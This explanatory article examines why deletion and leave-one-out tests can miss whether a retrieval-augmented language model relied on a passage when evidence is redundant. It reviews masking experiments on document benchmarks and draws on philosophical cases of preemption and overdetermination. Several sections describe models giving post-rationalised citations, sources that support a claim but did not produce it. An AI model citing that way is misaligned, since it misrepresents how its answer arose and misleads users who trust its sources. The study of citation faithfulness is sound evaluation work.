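# Redundant evidence and the limits of deletion tests for faithfulness

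## What a deletion test does and what it assumes

A deletion test checks whether a language model relied on a piece of text. The tester removes the text from the model's input, asks the same question again and compares the new answer with the old one. The tester treats a changed answer as a sign that the model relied on the text, and an unchanged answer as a sign that it did not. Researchers use the test to find out which of several documents influenced an answer, and whether the document a model cites is one of them. The test can miss a document's influence when the evidence is redundant, because the model can still get the same answer from a second document that contains the same fact.

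### How a grounded model answers and cites

A language model can answer many questions from its parametric memory, which is what it absorbed in training. A grounded model is a language model asked to answer from documents supplied with the question. This is usually done with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component selects passages that look relevant, often five or ten, and software adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer that cites the passages, but nothing forces it to use them, and it can still draw on its memory.

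Commercial systems work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, describes software that splits a plain-text document into sentences, the smallest units the model can cite. The response is divided into blocks, each of which can contain a single claim and the locations of the sentences cited for it. Anthropic promises passages that "support each claim", but does not promise that those passages led the model to make the claim.

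Some systems write the whole answer first and then run a second search for documents that agree with it, so the citation cannot reflect how the model arrived at the answer. Others prompt the model to produce the answer and citations together. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) consider this second design more promising, though it doesn't guarantee faithful citations. The model they studied, Cohere's Command R+, predicts which documents are relevant, then predicts which it will cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes one with them.

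### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim. To be faithful, a citation must be correct, and the document must also have been supplied to the model and have causally influenced the claim, so a correct citation can still be unfaithful.

In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that contains this answer. If the model took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. If it already had the answer and then looked for a document that supported it, the printed answer would be the same, but the citation would be post-rationalised, meaning that it supports the claim but played no part in producing it.

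A correct citation may be enough for a reader who only wants a place to verify the claim, but not for one who trusts the answer because the source is good, or who expects a correction in the document to show up in the answer. Automated citation checkers mostly serve the first reader, because they test whether the passage entails the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) summarises this test as "Could this source support the claim?" rather than "Did this source cause the claim?", so a post-rationalised citation passes it by its nature.

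Van Dort and Heuss also studied the internal activations of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran it once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, swapped activations between the runs, and recorded which swaps made a citation appear or disappear. The decision to cite depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name occurring in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation at the answer was not among the strongest influences. The experiment covers only one fairly small model on short factual questions, but it shows that citing can happen in parallel with answering rather than as a result of it.

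A cruder experiment supports the same conclusion. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. The citation went to the passage with the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set drawn from the web.

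Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% with a similar method. The figures are hard to compare, partly because Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, whereas Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence. Neither experiment shows where the answer came from. "Heath Ledger" may well have come from the Ledger article both times, with only the citation marker pointing to the wrong document. To learn whether a passage influenced the answer, a tester has to alter or remove the passage.

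### Removing a passage and scoring the result

The simplest deletion test requires only the ability to ask the model questions. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) describes one used in RAGONITE, a question-answering system for company wikis. The software removes a piece of evidence from the prompt, has a model answer again, and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. Because a model may word its answer differently between runs, the software repeats this several times and averages the similarities. The evidence's contribution is one minus this average.

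A finer version leaves the answer alone and asks how probable the model finds it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage as

log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages but this one)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to its own original answer, given the question and the passages listed. Suppose the answer has probability 0.90 with everything in place. If removing a passage brings it down to 0.30, the score (in natural logarithms) is about 1.10. If the probability only slips to 0.88, the score is about 0.02. A score near zero means that the model would have found its answer about as likely without the passage, and a negative score means that the passage was making the answer less likely.

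Computing the full score is slow because the model must process the complete prompt once, then again with each passage removed. Much of the technical work aims to speed this up. Liu and colleagues report speed-ups of more than 300-fold, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) still aims to estimate leave-one-out values. Access can also be an obstacle. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that models available only through a company's interface typically do not expose the probabilities the formula needs, so outside testers have to use the ask-again version.

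Deleting a passage has a measurable effect when the passage carries information that the model cannot get elsewhere. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed one passage, usually one that the model had reported using, for each of 200 questions that require combining facts. The share of correct answers fell from 58.5% to 28.5%, compared with 22% in a separate control run with no passages.

### The hidden assumption

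If the answer stays the same when a passage is deleted, the answer does not depend on that passage. Concluding that the model did not use the passage requires a further assumption, that the answer depends on every passage the model used.

RAGONITE infers that if deleting a piece of evidence does not change the answer much, that evidence is unlikely to have played any major role. It also notes that this inference can fail because a search component may retrieve two pieces of evidence with the same content, so that when one is deleted, the other makes up for it. RAGONITE therefore groups similar pieces and deletes each group as a whole, which helps as long as the redundant pieces resemble each other.

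Wallat and colleagues propose a condition that any faithful citation should meet: if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either make a different statement or reach the same statement in a different way, perhaps from another document or from memory. A citation can therefore be faithful even when the answer doesn't change, and a deletion test would miss it. They did not test this condition, because telling whether the process changed requires a better view of the model's internals than current methods give.

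In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) explain that removing a passage shows how much it contributes to the likelihood of a claim, not whether the claim came from that passage. When the evidence is redundant, the likelihood drops only slightly, whichever source the claim came from.

### A bridge with three paths to its date

An invented case makes the failure easy to follow. A user asks a grounded model in what year a certain bridge opened, and the prompt contains five passages:

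- A gives the year as 1931.
- B repeats that the bridge opened in 1931.
- C places the opening in the year after Mayor Ellis took office.
- D gives 1930 as the year Ellis took office.
- E has no bearing on the question.

This simplified model has no memory of the bridge. It answers 1931 if it has A, or B, or both C and D. Otherwise it says it does not know. A alone, B alone, and C with D are three evidence paths, meaning that each can yield the answer without the others. B is a copy of A because by itself it states the same fact with the same value. C and D are not copies, and each is useful only with the other.

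| Deleted | Paths still intact | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | B; C with D | 1931 |
| B | A; C with D | 1931 |
| C | A; B | 1931 |
| D | A; B | 1931 |
| E | A; B; C with D | 1931 |
| A and B | C with D | 1931 |

All five single deletions leave the answer unchanged. If the model gives 1931 a probability of 1 whenever a path is intact, every leave-one-out score is log 1 − log 1, or zero. Passage A, which states the answer outright, gets the same score as E, which is irrelevant. Deleting A and B together also leaves the answer unchanged, although a tester who removed every passage containing "1931" would have good reason to think the fact was gone.

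*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives a rule that uses leave-one-out scores to label each passage as either supporting the answer or covered by the model's own knowledge. When no score is above zero, the rule labels every passage as covered by the model's own knowledge. In the bridge example, the rule would therefore attribute the answer to knowledge that the model does not have.

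Real prompts also contain redundant evidence. One of Jain and Vedam's questions asked the model to identify a book series, and two of the retrieved articles, on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*, were relevant to the answer. Removing either article alone did not change the answer, but removing both led the model to name a different series. The measured rates at which single deletions mislead in this way are not small.

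### Three questions that one test cannot answer

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of long documents full of charts and tables, separates three questions that testers easily confuse, and what follows depends on keeping them separate.

Passage necessity means that the answer changes when the tester removes one passage and leaves the rest. In the bridge example, removing any one of the five passages leaves the answer unchanged, so the test correctly finds each one unnecessary. Passage A is unnecessary even though it is enough on its own to produce the answer 1931. The mistake is to infer from this that the answer does not rest on the documents. Yuan and colleagues describe a system, EVICT, that masks the region of a page a model cites (their equivalent of a passage) and withholds the answer if it stays the same. Given the bridge question and a citation to A,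 such a system would suppress a correct answer with a correct citation.

Fact dependence is whether the answer changes when the tester removes every path to the fact in the supplied evidence. Here it does, because the model has no way to reach 1931 once A, B and either C or D are gone. In their version of this test, Yuan and colleagues mask every place that states the fact by itself, which for the bridge means A and B. They class passages that establish a fact only jointly as a combination, not a copy, so their test would leave the route through Mayor Ellis open, whereas a test of fact dependence also has to remove C or D.

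Source attribution concerns which of the available paths the model used, and a faithful citation has to get this right. Deleting passages does not establish which path that was. Suppose two models both follow the bridge rule. One looks for a passage stating the year and uses the mayor's term only if it finds none. The other first works out the date from the mayor's term and falls back on A or B. Keeping or removing each of the five passages gives 32 combinations, and the two models give the same answer for every one. A tester who ran all 32 would know which passages suffice and which removals change the answer, but not whether a citation to A was faithful.

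## How often removing one passage gives the wrong verdict

Deleting a single passage can mislead only if the prompt contains another way to reach the answer and the model can use it. Yuan and colleagues measured both conditions in October 2026. They counted how often documents repeat a fact, then covered one or all of the places that state it and checked whether models could still answer.

### How often documents repeat a fact

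The count covers 420 questions from two benchmarks. MMLongBench-Doc has questions about long PDFs and lists the pages that contain the evidence for each answer. MMDocRAG supplies 15 candidate quotes with each question, some text and some images, and marks the ones an answer should cite. Researchers call the evidence marked by a benchmark "gold evidence", and Yuan and colleagues looked for copies of it elsewhere. For example, one question is about the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in earlier elections. The gold evidence is a chart on page 7 that shows 92%, but the figure also appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

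Anthropic's model Claude annotated the questions under a written protocol. It listed the facts each answer needs, checked the gold evidence and searched for copies. Loose restatements, such as "about a third" for 33%, did not count as copies. Two people then re-annotated 60 of the questions without seeing Claude's labels. They agreed closely with each other and confirmed 28 of the 30 questions that Claude had labelled as having a copy. Both also found copies in four of the 30 that Claude had labelled as having none, so Claude's errors mostly made copies look rarer than they are.

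In the main MMLongBench-Doc test sample, 30 of 154 questions (19.5%) had a copy outside the gold evidence. In MMDocRAG, 28% of questions had a candidate quote outside the gold evidence that could supply a required fact by itself. Correcting for the human review raises these figures to 30–33% and 34–36%, but the correction is imprecise because it uses only 15 supposedly copy-free questions per benchmark. Yuan and colleagues found a rate of 43% in an earlier sample of 60 MMLongBench-Doc questions, which they used to settle the protocol. They could not fully explain the difference and base their estimate on the later sample.

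Copies were much more common in some types of document than in others. With both MMLongBench-Doc samples combined, 14 of 26 questions on financial reports (54%) had a copy, compared with one of 24 on tutorial slides. Companies often give the same figure in several financial statements and again in a summary. In about half of the test questions with copies, a copy took a different form from the gold evidence, typically a sentence restating a value from a chart. RAGONITE's remedy, which groups similar pieces and deletes them together, could easily miss such a pair.

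Plain text collections show the same contrast. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) split passages into single facts and used a language model to judge whether another passage in the collection stated the same fact.

| Collection | Facts also found in another passage |
|---|---|
| US company annual reports | 63.2% |
| US patents | 49.7% |
| US federal law | 25.1% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4% |

These figures are shares of facts, while Yuan and colleagues report shares of questions, so the two are not directly comparable, but financial documents have the highest share in both studies. The Wikipedia passages come from HotpotQA, a popular set of questions that require combining facts from two articles. A deletion test that performs well on HotpotQA has therefore been tried on few copied facts, and may do worse on a company's own files.

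A copy matters to a deletion test only if it reaches the prompt. This is likely because search components select passages relevant to the same question. Yuan and colleagues ran an ordinary keyword search on 48 questions whose evidence had a copy on another page. For half of the questions, the top five pages included both a gold page and a copy.

### Masking one instance and masking all of them

For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues assembled 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 control facts whose key number or phrase seemed to occur only in the gold region. Each prompt contained six pages: those with the gold evidence or a copy of it, and others that a keyword search had ranked as relevant. Three models read images of the pages, with gray boxes over the masked lines. A fourth read the text, with a placeholder where lines were missing.

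Each model answered the questions with nothing masked, then with only the gold evidence masked, then with the gold evidence and all its annotated copies masked. The table covers only facts that have copies, and only questions the model got right with nothing masked.

| Model | Correct with nothing masked | Still correct with gold masked | Still correct with all instances masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
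| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 25 (86%) | 9 (31%) | 16 (55%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 20 (77%) | 8 (31%) | 12 (46%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 30 (94%) | 17 (53%) | 13 (41%) |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 19 (76%) | 5 (20%) | 14 (56%) |

The last column shows how often the single mask hides a dependence on the document. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 25 of its 29 correct answers when the gold evidence was masked. Of those 25, 16 became wrong once the copies were masked too, so they did depend on the fact being somewhere in the input. A tester who used only the single mask might conclude that none of the 25 came from the pages. Across the four models, 41–56% of all correct answers survived the single mask but became wrong when the copies were also masked. These made up 43–74% of the answers that survived the single mask.

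In most of the nine cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered correctly with everything masked, the value was still visible in a logo, chart or picture, or a long title appeared again elsewhere. These cases therefore do not show that the answers came from its training, and the true difference may be larger than 55%.

Masking every instance also covers more of the page, which could by itself confuse a model. To check this, Yuan and colleagues masked random lines with the same total area. This changed only 4–10% of answers, far less than the differences in the table.

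Another check went less well. If a fact occurs only in the gold evidence, masking it should make the model fail. Yuan and colleagues decided in advance to accept the method for a model only if the model still answered at most 20% of these controls correctly after masking, excluding any it could answer without a document. Qwen2.5-VL-7B (14.0%) and Qwen3-4B (11.6%) passed. InternVL3-8B (20.4%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (28.4%) failed, so under the study's rule the masking is not validated for those two models.

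Yuan and colleagues then read the controls that had survived. In 8 of InternVL3-8B's 11 cases and 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 19, the fact was still in the input, for instance on another page or in a picture. Yuan and colleagues had missed these copies when they searched for facts that occurred only once. An answer that survives for this reason survives both masks, so the flaw would reduce the measured difference. The argument is sound, but they made it after seeing the results. The two models that passed provide firmer evidence and show the largest differences, 55% and 56%.

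The estimates are rough because they are based on only 25 to 32 answers per model. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 37% to 75%, and the lowest bound for any model is 23%. The facts were not selected at random, and only 81 of the 154 prompts came from the main test sample. On those 81 prompts alone, the difference was 40–55%, based on 10 to 14 answers per model. By design, every prompt for a fact with a copy included that copy, so the experiment measures only how often a single mask misleads when a copy is present.

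### Rules built on a single deletion

Some systems act on the result of a single deletion. EVICT (Varun Kotte, 2026) masks the region the model cited and withholds the answer if it barely changes. The reasoning is that an answer that stays the same without the cited region was probably not based on it.

Yuan and colleagues calculated how many correct answers this rule would withhold if the model always cited the gold evidence. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it would withhold 86% of them when the fact had a copy and 16% when the fact seemed to occur only once. In practice, only 18% of the regions the model cited overlapped the fact at all, and masking an irrelevant part of the page naturally leaves the answer unchanged. Yuan and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about deployed systems. They also note that Kotte lists duplicated evidence as a known failure of the test and advises against using the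 test for questions about charts, where the answers that stay the same after masking are mostly correct.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tests citations by removing each retrieved document in turn and scoring, from 0 to 1, how much the answer and its citations change. It labels a cited document a "hallucinated citation" if the score is below a threshold. A genuine source could get this label if the prompt also contains a copy of it, because removing only one of the two may change very little.

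The threshold is also a problem because it is never lower than the median score for the question, so a cited document can fall below it just because other documents scored higher. In the worked example, a model correctly answered that the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited the right two articles, but one of them was labelled a hallucinated citation. The average score across the ten documents was 0.97, so the lowest must have been at least about 0.65. Removing the article labelled as hallucinated had therefore changed the output considerably. Faizan and Alharthi warn that a low score does not prove a document had no effect.

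Deletion can also determine which questions end up in a benchmark. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, built a set of 296,000 questions, each linked to the part of a page that supports the answer. To find that part, their software masks each paragraph, table or picture in turn and computes

log perplexity(answer | page with the element masked) − log perplexity(answer | full page)

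Perplexity measures how unlikely the answer is under the model, averaged over the answer's tokens (the word fragments the model processes). Each element's score is its leave-one-out score divided by the number of tokens in the answer. The software picks the element with the highest score. It drops the question if that score is below 0.1 (a fall of about 10% in the typical probability of a token) or if the second-highest score is within 0.1 of it.

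De Grandis and colleagues added this filter partly to remove answers that appear more than once on a page, because they wanted each answer to have a single correct location. When two paragraphs state the same fact, both score close to zero, like passages A and B in the bridge example, so the software drops the question.

Yuan and colleagues examined how this affects the mix of questions. They had annotated 145 questions that were candidates for the MMLongBench-Doc part of the benchmark. DocAttriBench includes 78 of the 115 without a copy (68%), but only 11 of the 30 with one (37%). The gap appears for every type of evidence. For example, the benchmark includes one of the eight table questions with copies and 13 of the 23 without. They did not have the filtering records, so they cannot show that the filter removed the missing questions.

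The filter checks one page at a time, so a copy on another page could not have triggered it directly. But facts with a copy elsewhere were also more likely to be repeated on the gold page. For 50% of them, the key number or phrase appeared in two or more blocks of text on that page, compared with 16% of other facts.

The remaining links are mostly accurate. Of the 45 that Yuan and colleagues could check, 40 covered the gold evidence. But the benchmark underrepresents questions on which single deletions fail, so methods based on single deletions will look more reliable on it than they are. The same selection affects De Grandis and colleagues' own check that the chosen regions are necessary. They had filtered the questions with a model from the same family as Qwen2.5. Masking the region made the answer less likely in 98.8% of sampled cases for Qwen2.5, but in 88.9% for InternVL2.5, a model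 from another family.

### When either of two passages is enough

The masking experiment dealt with copies, but two passages that say different things can also back each other up. Jain and Vedam tested this on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had retrieved at least two of the articles marked as support. They removed each of two articles alone, then both together, and measured the answer's word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell by an average of 0.205 and 0.186 when they removed one article, and by 0.493 when they removed both.

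In seven of the 51 questions (13.7%), including the *Animorphs* question, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both broke the answer. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 7% to 26%.

Jain and Vedam call this pattern "complementary" and suggest that the two articles are jointly necessary, but the seven questions show the opposite of what the word usually means. Passages are usually called complements when each is useful only with the other, like the two passages about Mayor Ellis in the bridge example. Removing either one breaks the answer unless there is another path to it.

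| | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (both needed) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Substitutes (either is enough) | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

The two articles in each of those seven questions were substitutes. At least one was necessary, but either was enough given everything else available to the model. Removing one passage at a time misses substitutes like these, though it does detect complements, where both passages are needed.

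Most of the substitutes were probably not copies, because Cho and Lee rarely found repeated facts in HotpotQA's Wikipedia passages. The model may have combined the remaining article with another passage or with information from its training, since it could answer some HotpotQA questions without any passages. A search for repeated facts would not find this kind of redundancy.

One average in the same results table is hard to reconcile with the others. Jain and Vedam report that the joint removal lowered the score by 0.046 more, on average, than the more harmful of the two single removals. The joint removal lowered the score by 0.493 on average, so the more harmful single removal must have lowered it by 0.493 − 0.046 = 0.447. But the average drops from the two single removals add up to only 0.205 + 0.186 = 0.391. The average drop from the less harmful removal must therefore have been 0.391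 − 0.447 = −0.056, which means that this removal raised the score on average.

That is possible, because removing a passage can also remove a distraction, but it is odd for questions written to require both articles. If the milder removal had made no difference on average, the reported 0.046 would have been 0.102. Jain and Vedam do not discuss this, so the 0.046 needs checking against the results for individual questions before anyone relies on it. The count of seven questions does not depend on that figure.

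### What single deletions still get right

Yuan and colleagues stress that copies are common but far from universal, and most of the questions they annotated had none. When a fact seemed to occur only once, masking the gold evidence made between 67% and 89% of correct answers wrong, depending on the model. A tester will seldom find a copy in tutorial slides or ordinary Wikipedia articles.

Multiplying the share of questions with copies by the share of correct answers for which a single mask gave the wrong verdict yields a rough overall rate. If every copy reached the prompt, a single deletion would hide a dependence on the document for about 8–11% of correct answers on MMLongBench-Doc and 22–30% on financial reports. With five retrieved pages, the MMLongBench-Doc rate would be about half that, since only about half of the copies would be in the prompt. These figures are only indications,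 because they assume that the small, selected set of masked facts was typical.

A passage is unnecessary if the answer survives its removal, and that may be all that matters to someone who wants to shorten a prompt. But this holds only while the other passages stay in place. In the *Animorphs* example, a tester could correctly find that either article can be removed, delete both, and get the wrong series.

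## Telling apart duplicate causes, backup causes and joint causes

Philosophers found the weakness of deletion tests long before language models existed. Many of them define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. This definition fails when something else would have produced the same effect. Philosophers invented cases to study this failure, and these are useful to testers because each case stipulates what actually caused the effect, which a tester usually cannot see.

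### Dependence and chains of dependence

In 1748 David Hume wrote of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". David Lewis built a theory on this remark in *Causation* (1973). In this theory, an event e depends on an event c if both happened and e would not have happened without c. To judge what would have happened, Lewis imagines a situation without c that is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one, with the past left unchanged.

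A deletion test actually performs this thought experiment, so nobody has to argue about which imaginary situation is the most similar. But the removal must be complete. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, notes that people imagine a missing cause as "completely and cleanly excised from history", rather than replaced by something almost the same. Some of Yuan and colleagues' masks were incomplete because they left the value visible elsewhere.

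Lewis held that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation. One event causes another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) shows why the chain matters with the example of two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing the first pull the trigger, holds fire. The death does not depend on the first assassin, since the second would have fired instead. But the bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already given up. This chain makes the first assassin a cause of the death, and no such chain runs from the second.

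This is early preemption. One cause produces the effect, and something stops the backup well before the effect occurs. A grounded system can have the same structure. Suppose that software searches a company wiki and tells the model to use only the documents if it finds any, and to answer from memory otherwise. The search finds a passage, and the model answers from it, but it would have given the same answer from memory if the wiki had lacked the passage. Deleting the passage from the wiki therefore doesn't change the answer, whereas blanking it after the software has told the model to use only the documents makes the answer disappear, provided that the model follows its instructions.

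The match is good when software makes the choice in a separate step. It is looser when a model receives all the passages at once, because the network processes them all, and one computation doesn't have to stop when another starts.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Chains do not help if the backup remains available until the effect occurs. In a case from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Suzy's rock in mid-air depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on her rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's is right behind it. Philosophers call this late preemption, and Lewis's 1973 theory wrongly implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the shattering.

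A model that writes out its reasoning can behave like this. Given the bridge question, it finds 1931 in passage A, answers and stops. Without A, it would have worked out the date from Mayor Ellis's term. Erasing its note about A halfway through would not change the answer, because the model would then turn to C and D. The comparison with the rocks is imperfect because they arrive in a definite order, while the order of a model's written reasoning may not match the order in which the network settled on its answer.

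If the two rocks strike together, the shattering is symmetrically overdetermined, meaning that both causes operate and each would have been enough. There is again no chain from either throw to the shattering. Lewis did not count this against the theory, because he had no firm opinion about the right verdict. He later wrote that perhaps each throw is a cause and perhaps neither is, but that it cannot be right to count only one.

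The matching prompt contains passages A and B, both giving 1931, and a model that draws on both. The comparison with rocks is loose because throwing a second rock does not change how the first one flies. In most language models, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier words to later ones. It divides a fixed total of weight among the earlier words, so a second copy can take some of the weight that the first would have had. When a tester deletes B, A may contribute more than it did before, so the new run does not show how much A contributed to the original answer.

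Memory can be one of the two causes. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, discusses a case from the philosopher Louis Loeb in which a man recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it. Loeb judges, and Schaffer agrees, that the man did remember the name. By the same reasoning, a model that draws on both its training and a passage has used its memory, even though the passage would have been enough. A tester can delete only the passage, not what the model learned in training.

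### An order that overrides another

In both kinds of preemption so far, something cuts a process short. In 2000 Jonathan Schaffer described a third kind, trumping, in which this need not happen. In Lewis's version, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers hear both orders and advance. Either order alone would have been enough, but because the soldiers always obey the senior officer, they advance on the major's order and not the sergeant's.

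Perhaps hearing the major blocks the sergeant's order somewhere in each soldier's brain, which would make this ordinary preemption. Lewis accepts that nobody knows, so he uses a fairy tale that rules out such blocking. By the laws of magic, what happens at midnight must match the first spell cast that day. Merlin casts a spell in the morning to turn the prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell in the evening. Merlin's spell causes the transformation, but nothing interrupts Morgana's, because there are no steps between a spell and its effect.

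A prompt can set up a ranking like the army's. Suppose the instructions say that the city register outranks newspapers, and both the register and a newspaper give 1931. The model reads both and bases its answer on the register. A model that gives priority to whichever passage comes first would follow the same rule as the laws of magic in the spell example. A model's memory can also outrank the documents, in which case a passage that agrees with its training makes no difference to the answer, even though the model has processed every word of it.

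The soldiers obey the major because the example is set up that way, but a model may follow a ranking of its sources on one question and ignore it on the next. The ranking also has no visible effect while the sources agree, so a tester has to make them disagree to find it.

### Causes that need each other

Joint causes are the easy case for deletion tests. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) describes Jane and Julie each giving Bob half of a lethal dose of poison. Neither half would have killed him alone, so his death depends on both. Passages C and D are joint causes of the answer when A and B are absent, so deleting either C or D changes the answer.

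One of the joint causes may be hidden in the model's memory. If the model has memorized when Ellis took office, it can answer from C without D. A tester who keeps only C and gets 1931 might conclude that C states the date, even though the answer also depended on that memorized fact.

A harder case lies between joint causes and duplicates. Suppose Jane gives someone half a lethal dose and Julie gives the same person a whole one. Dyrkolbotn reports that some theories count only Julie as a cause, while others count both. Intuition is little help because it shifts with the size of Jane's dose. Most people would leave her out if she gave 1% of a lethal dose but not if she gave 99%, and there is no obvious place to draw the line. Dyrkolbotn therefore counts anything that contributes as a cause, and proposes calling a possible cause preempted only when there is independent evidence that something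 preempted it.

A passage saying that the bridge opened "in the early 1930s" is like a partial dose when A is also in the prompt. Deleting it changes nothing, but that does not show that A prevented it from contributing. The proposal is a useful warning against inferring preemption from an unchanged answer, but it would be too lenient as a rule for citations. Jane's poison certainly entered Bob's body, whereas a model may make no use of a passage in its prompt. A checker that assumed that every passage that could have contributed did so would approve post-rationalised citations.

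### Mackie's sufficient sets

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a different kind of definition in 1965. When experts say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they mean that it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. The short circuit was not enough alone, since there also had to be something nearby to burn, and fires can start without a short circuit. Mackie called this an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

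In the bridge example, the minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if any passage is removed, are {A}, {B} and {C, D}. C and D are INUS conditions in the strict sense, while A and B are each sufficient alone. E belongs to none of these sets. This improves on the leave-one-out score, which didn't distinguish A from E because it was zero for both.

But belonging to a sufficient set does not show that a passage affected the answer. Lewis objects that a preempted backup also belongs to a sufficient set. Billy's throw, together with an intact bottle in its path when he threw, looks as sufficient for the bottle to break as Suzy's. If the model took the date straight from A, then B, C and D still belong to sufficient sets, even though the model did not use them.

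Mackie had a further requirement that would exclude them. As Schaffer explains, no sufficient set without the supposed cause may be present on the occasion. But this also excludes A because B is present, and B because A is present. C and D fail for the same reason, so the bridge example has no individual cause left. Mackie's account therefore gives the same result as single deletion if it includes this requirement, and otherwise identifies every passage that could have produced the answer.

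Lewis also points out that mixing relevant and irrelevant material in every item can defeat the rule against unnecessary members. Search software often does this by accident. If it puts D's sentence about Mayor Ellis into the same passage as a page on bridge paint, the whole passage becomes indispensable to the pair, including the text about paint. Which sets are minimal therefore depends partly on where the software cuts the text.

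### Influence on how and when

Lewis eventually considered when and how the effect occurs, as well as whether it occurs. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would still have shattered the bottle, but slightly later and in a slightly different way, since his rock has a different weight and spin.

The leave-one-out score similarly picks up small differences, which is a problem because almost everything makes some small difference. A poison victim who has eaten dinner dies more slowly, but it sounds wrong to say that dinner caused the death. The gravity of a distant planet slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, and so does the gravity of Billy's rock. Likewise, deleting the irrelevant passage E shortens the prompt and may slightly change the probability of 1931.

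A sizeable score can also mislead, because something can make an outcome more likely without causing it. In another of Lewis's examples, terrorists put unreliable bombs on two planes, and only the one on Flight 13 explodes. A newspaper prints the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The bomb on Flight 17 made that headline more likely but did not cause it. Similarly, suppose that on each run a model has an independent 60% chance of detecting each of two copies, A and B, and answers 1931 if it detects at least one. The probability of 1931 is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 with both copies present and 0.60 with one, so each copy's leave-one-out score is log 0.84 − log 0.60, or about 0.34. B has that score even on a run in which the model detected only A, although B did not cause the answer on that run.

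Lewis admits that he has no way to exclude such cases without already assuming which chain of events caused the effect. His main proposal, which he restricts to cases without chance, is to alter the cause as well as remove it. Event c influences event e if a substantial range of alterations of c, none too distant from what happened, would have led to a range of alterations of e, at least some of which differ from each other. Lewis compares this to wiggling one part of an unfamiliar machine to see what else moves. The bottle breaks differently if Suzy aims at its neck instead of its side, but not if Billy does. If the major shouts "Retreat!", the soldiers retreat, whatever the sergeant says.

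For documents, the natural alteration is to replace the date. Suppose the model takes the year from A and uses B only if A is missing. Changing the date in A to 1932 changes the answer to 1932, while changing the date in B leaves the answer at 1931. Deleting either passage alone would also have left the answer at 1931, so only the alteration shows that the model treats the two passages differently.

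The result is harder to interpret if the model uses both copies. Changing one date makes two sources that agreed conflict, and the model may then give one date, give both or decline to answer. None of these responses necessarily shows how it used the sources when they agreed.

The philosopher Simon Keller describes a similar problem. Suppose a sergeant and a major both shout "Retreat!" to soldiers who know that the sergeant is better placed to see danger. The soldiers infer from the sergeant's order that they are in danger, so they run. Had the sergeant shouted anything else, they would have obeyed the major and retreated anyway. The sergeant's order caused the retreat, even though changing it would have made no difference. Lewis replies that we can imagine a different order while holding fixed the soldiers' decision to trust the sergeant this time. A tester who can only edit the prompt cannot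 hold the model's reliance on A fixed in this way. If the tester changes A from 1931 to 1731, the model may reject 1731 as too early for a steel bridge and report the 1931 in B, even if it had been relying on A.

Critics also say that Lewis's condition of influence is too easy to meet. If Billy had thrown much earlier, he would have broken the bottle himself, so Lewis has to class that alteration as too distant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this requires some measure of distance. It also describes an objection based on Jonathan Bennett's case of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influenced when the fire happened, but people would ordinarily say that it caused the delay, not the fire.

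### When a checker stands behind the answer

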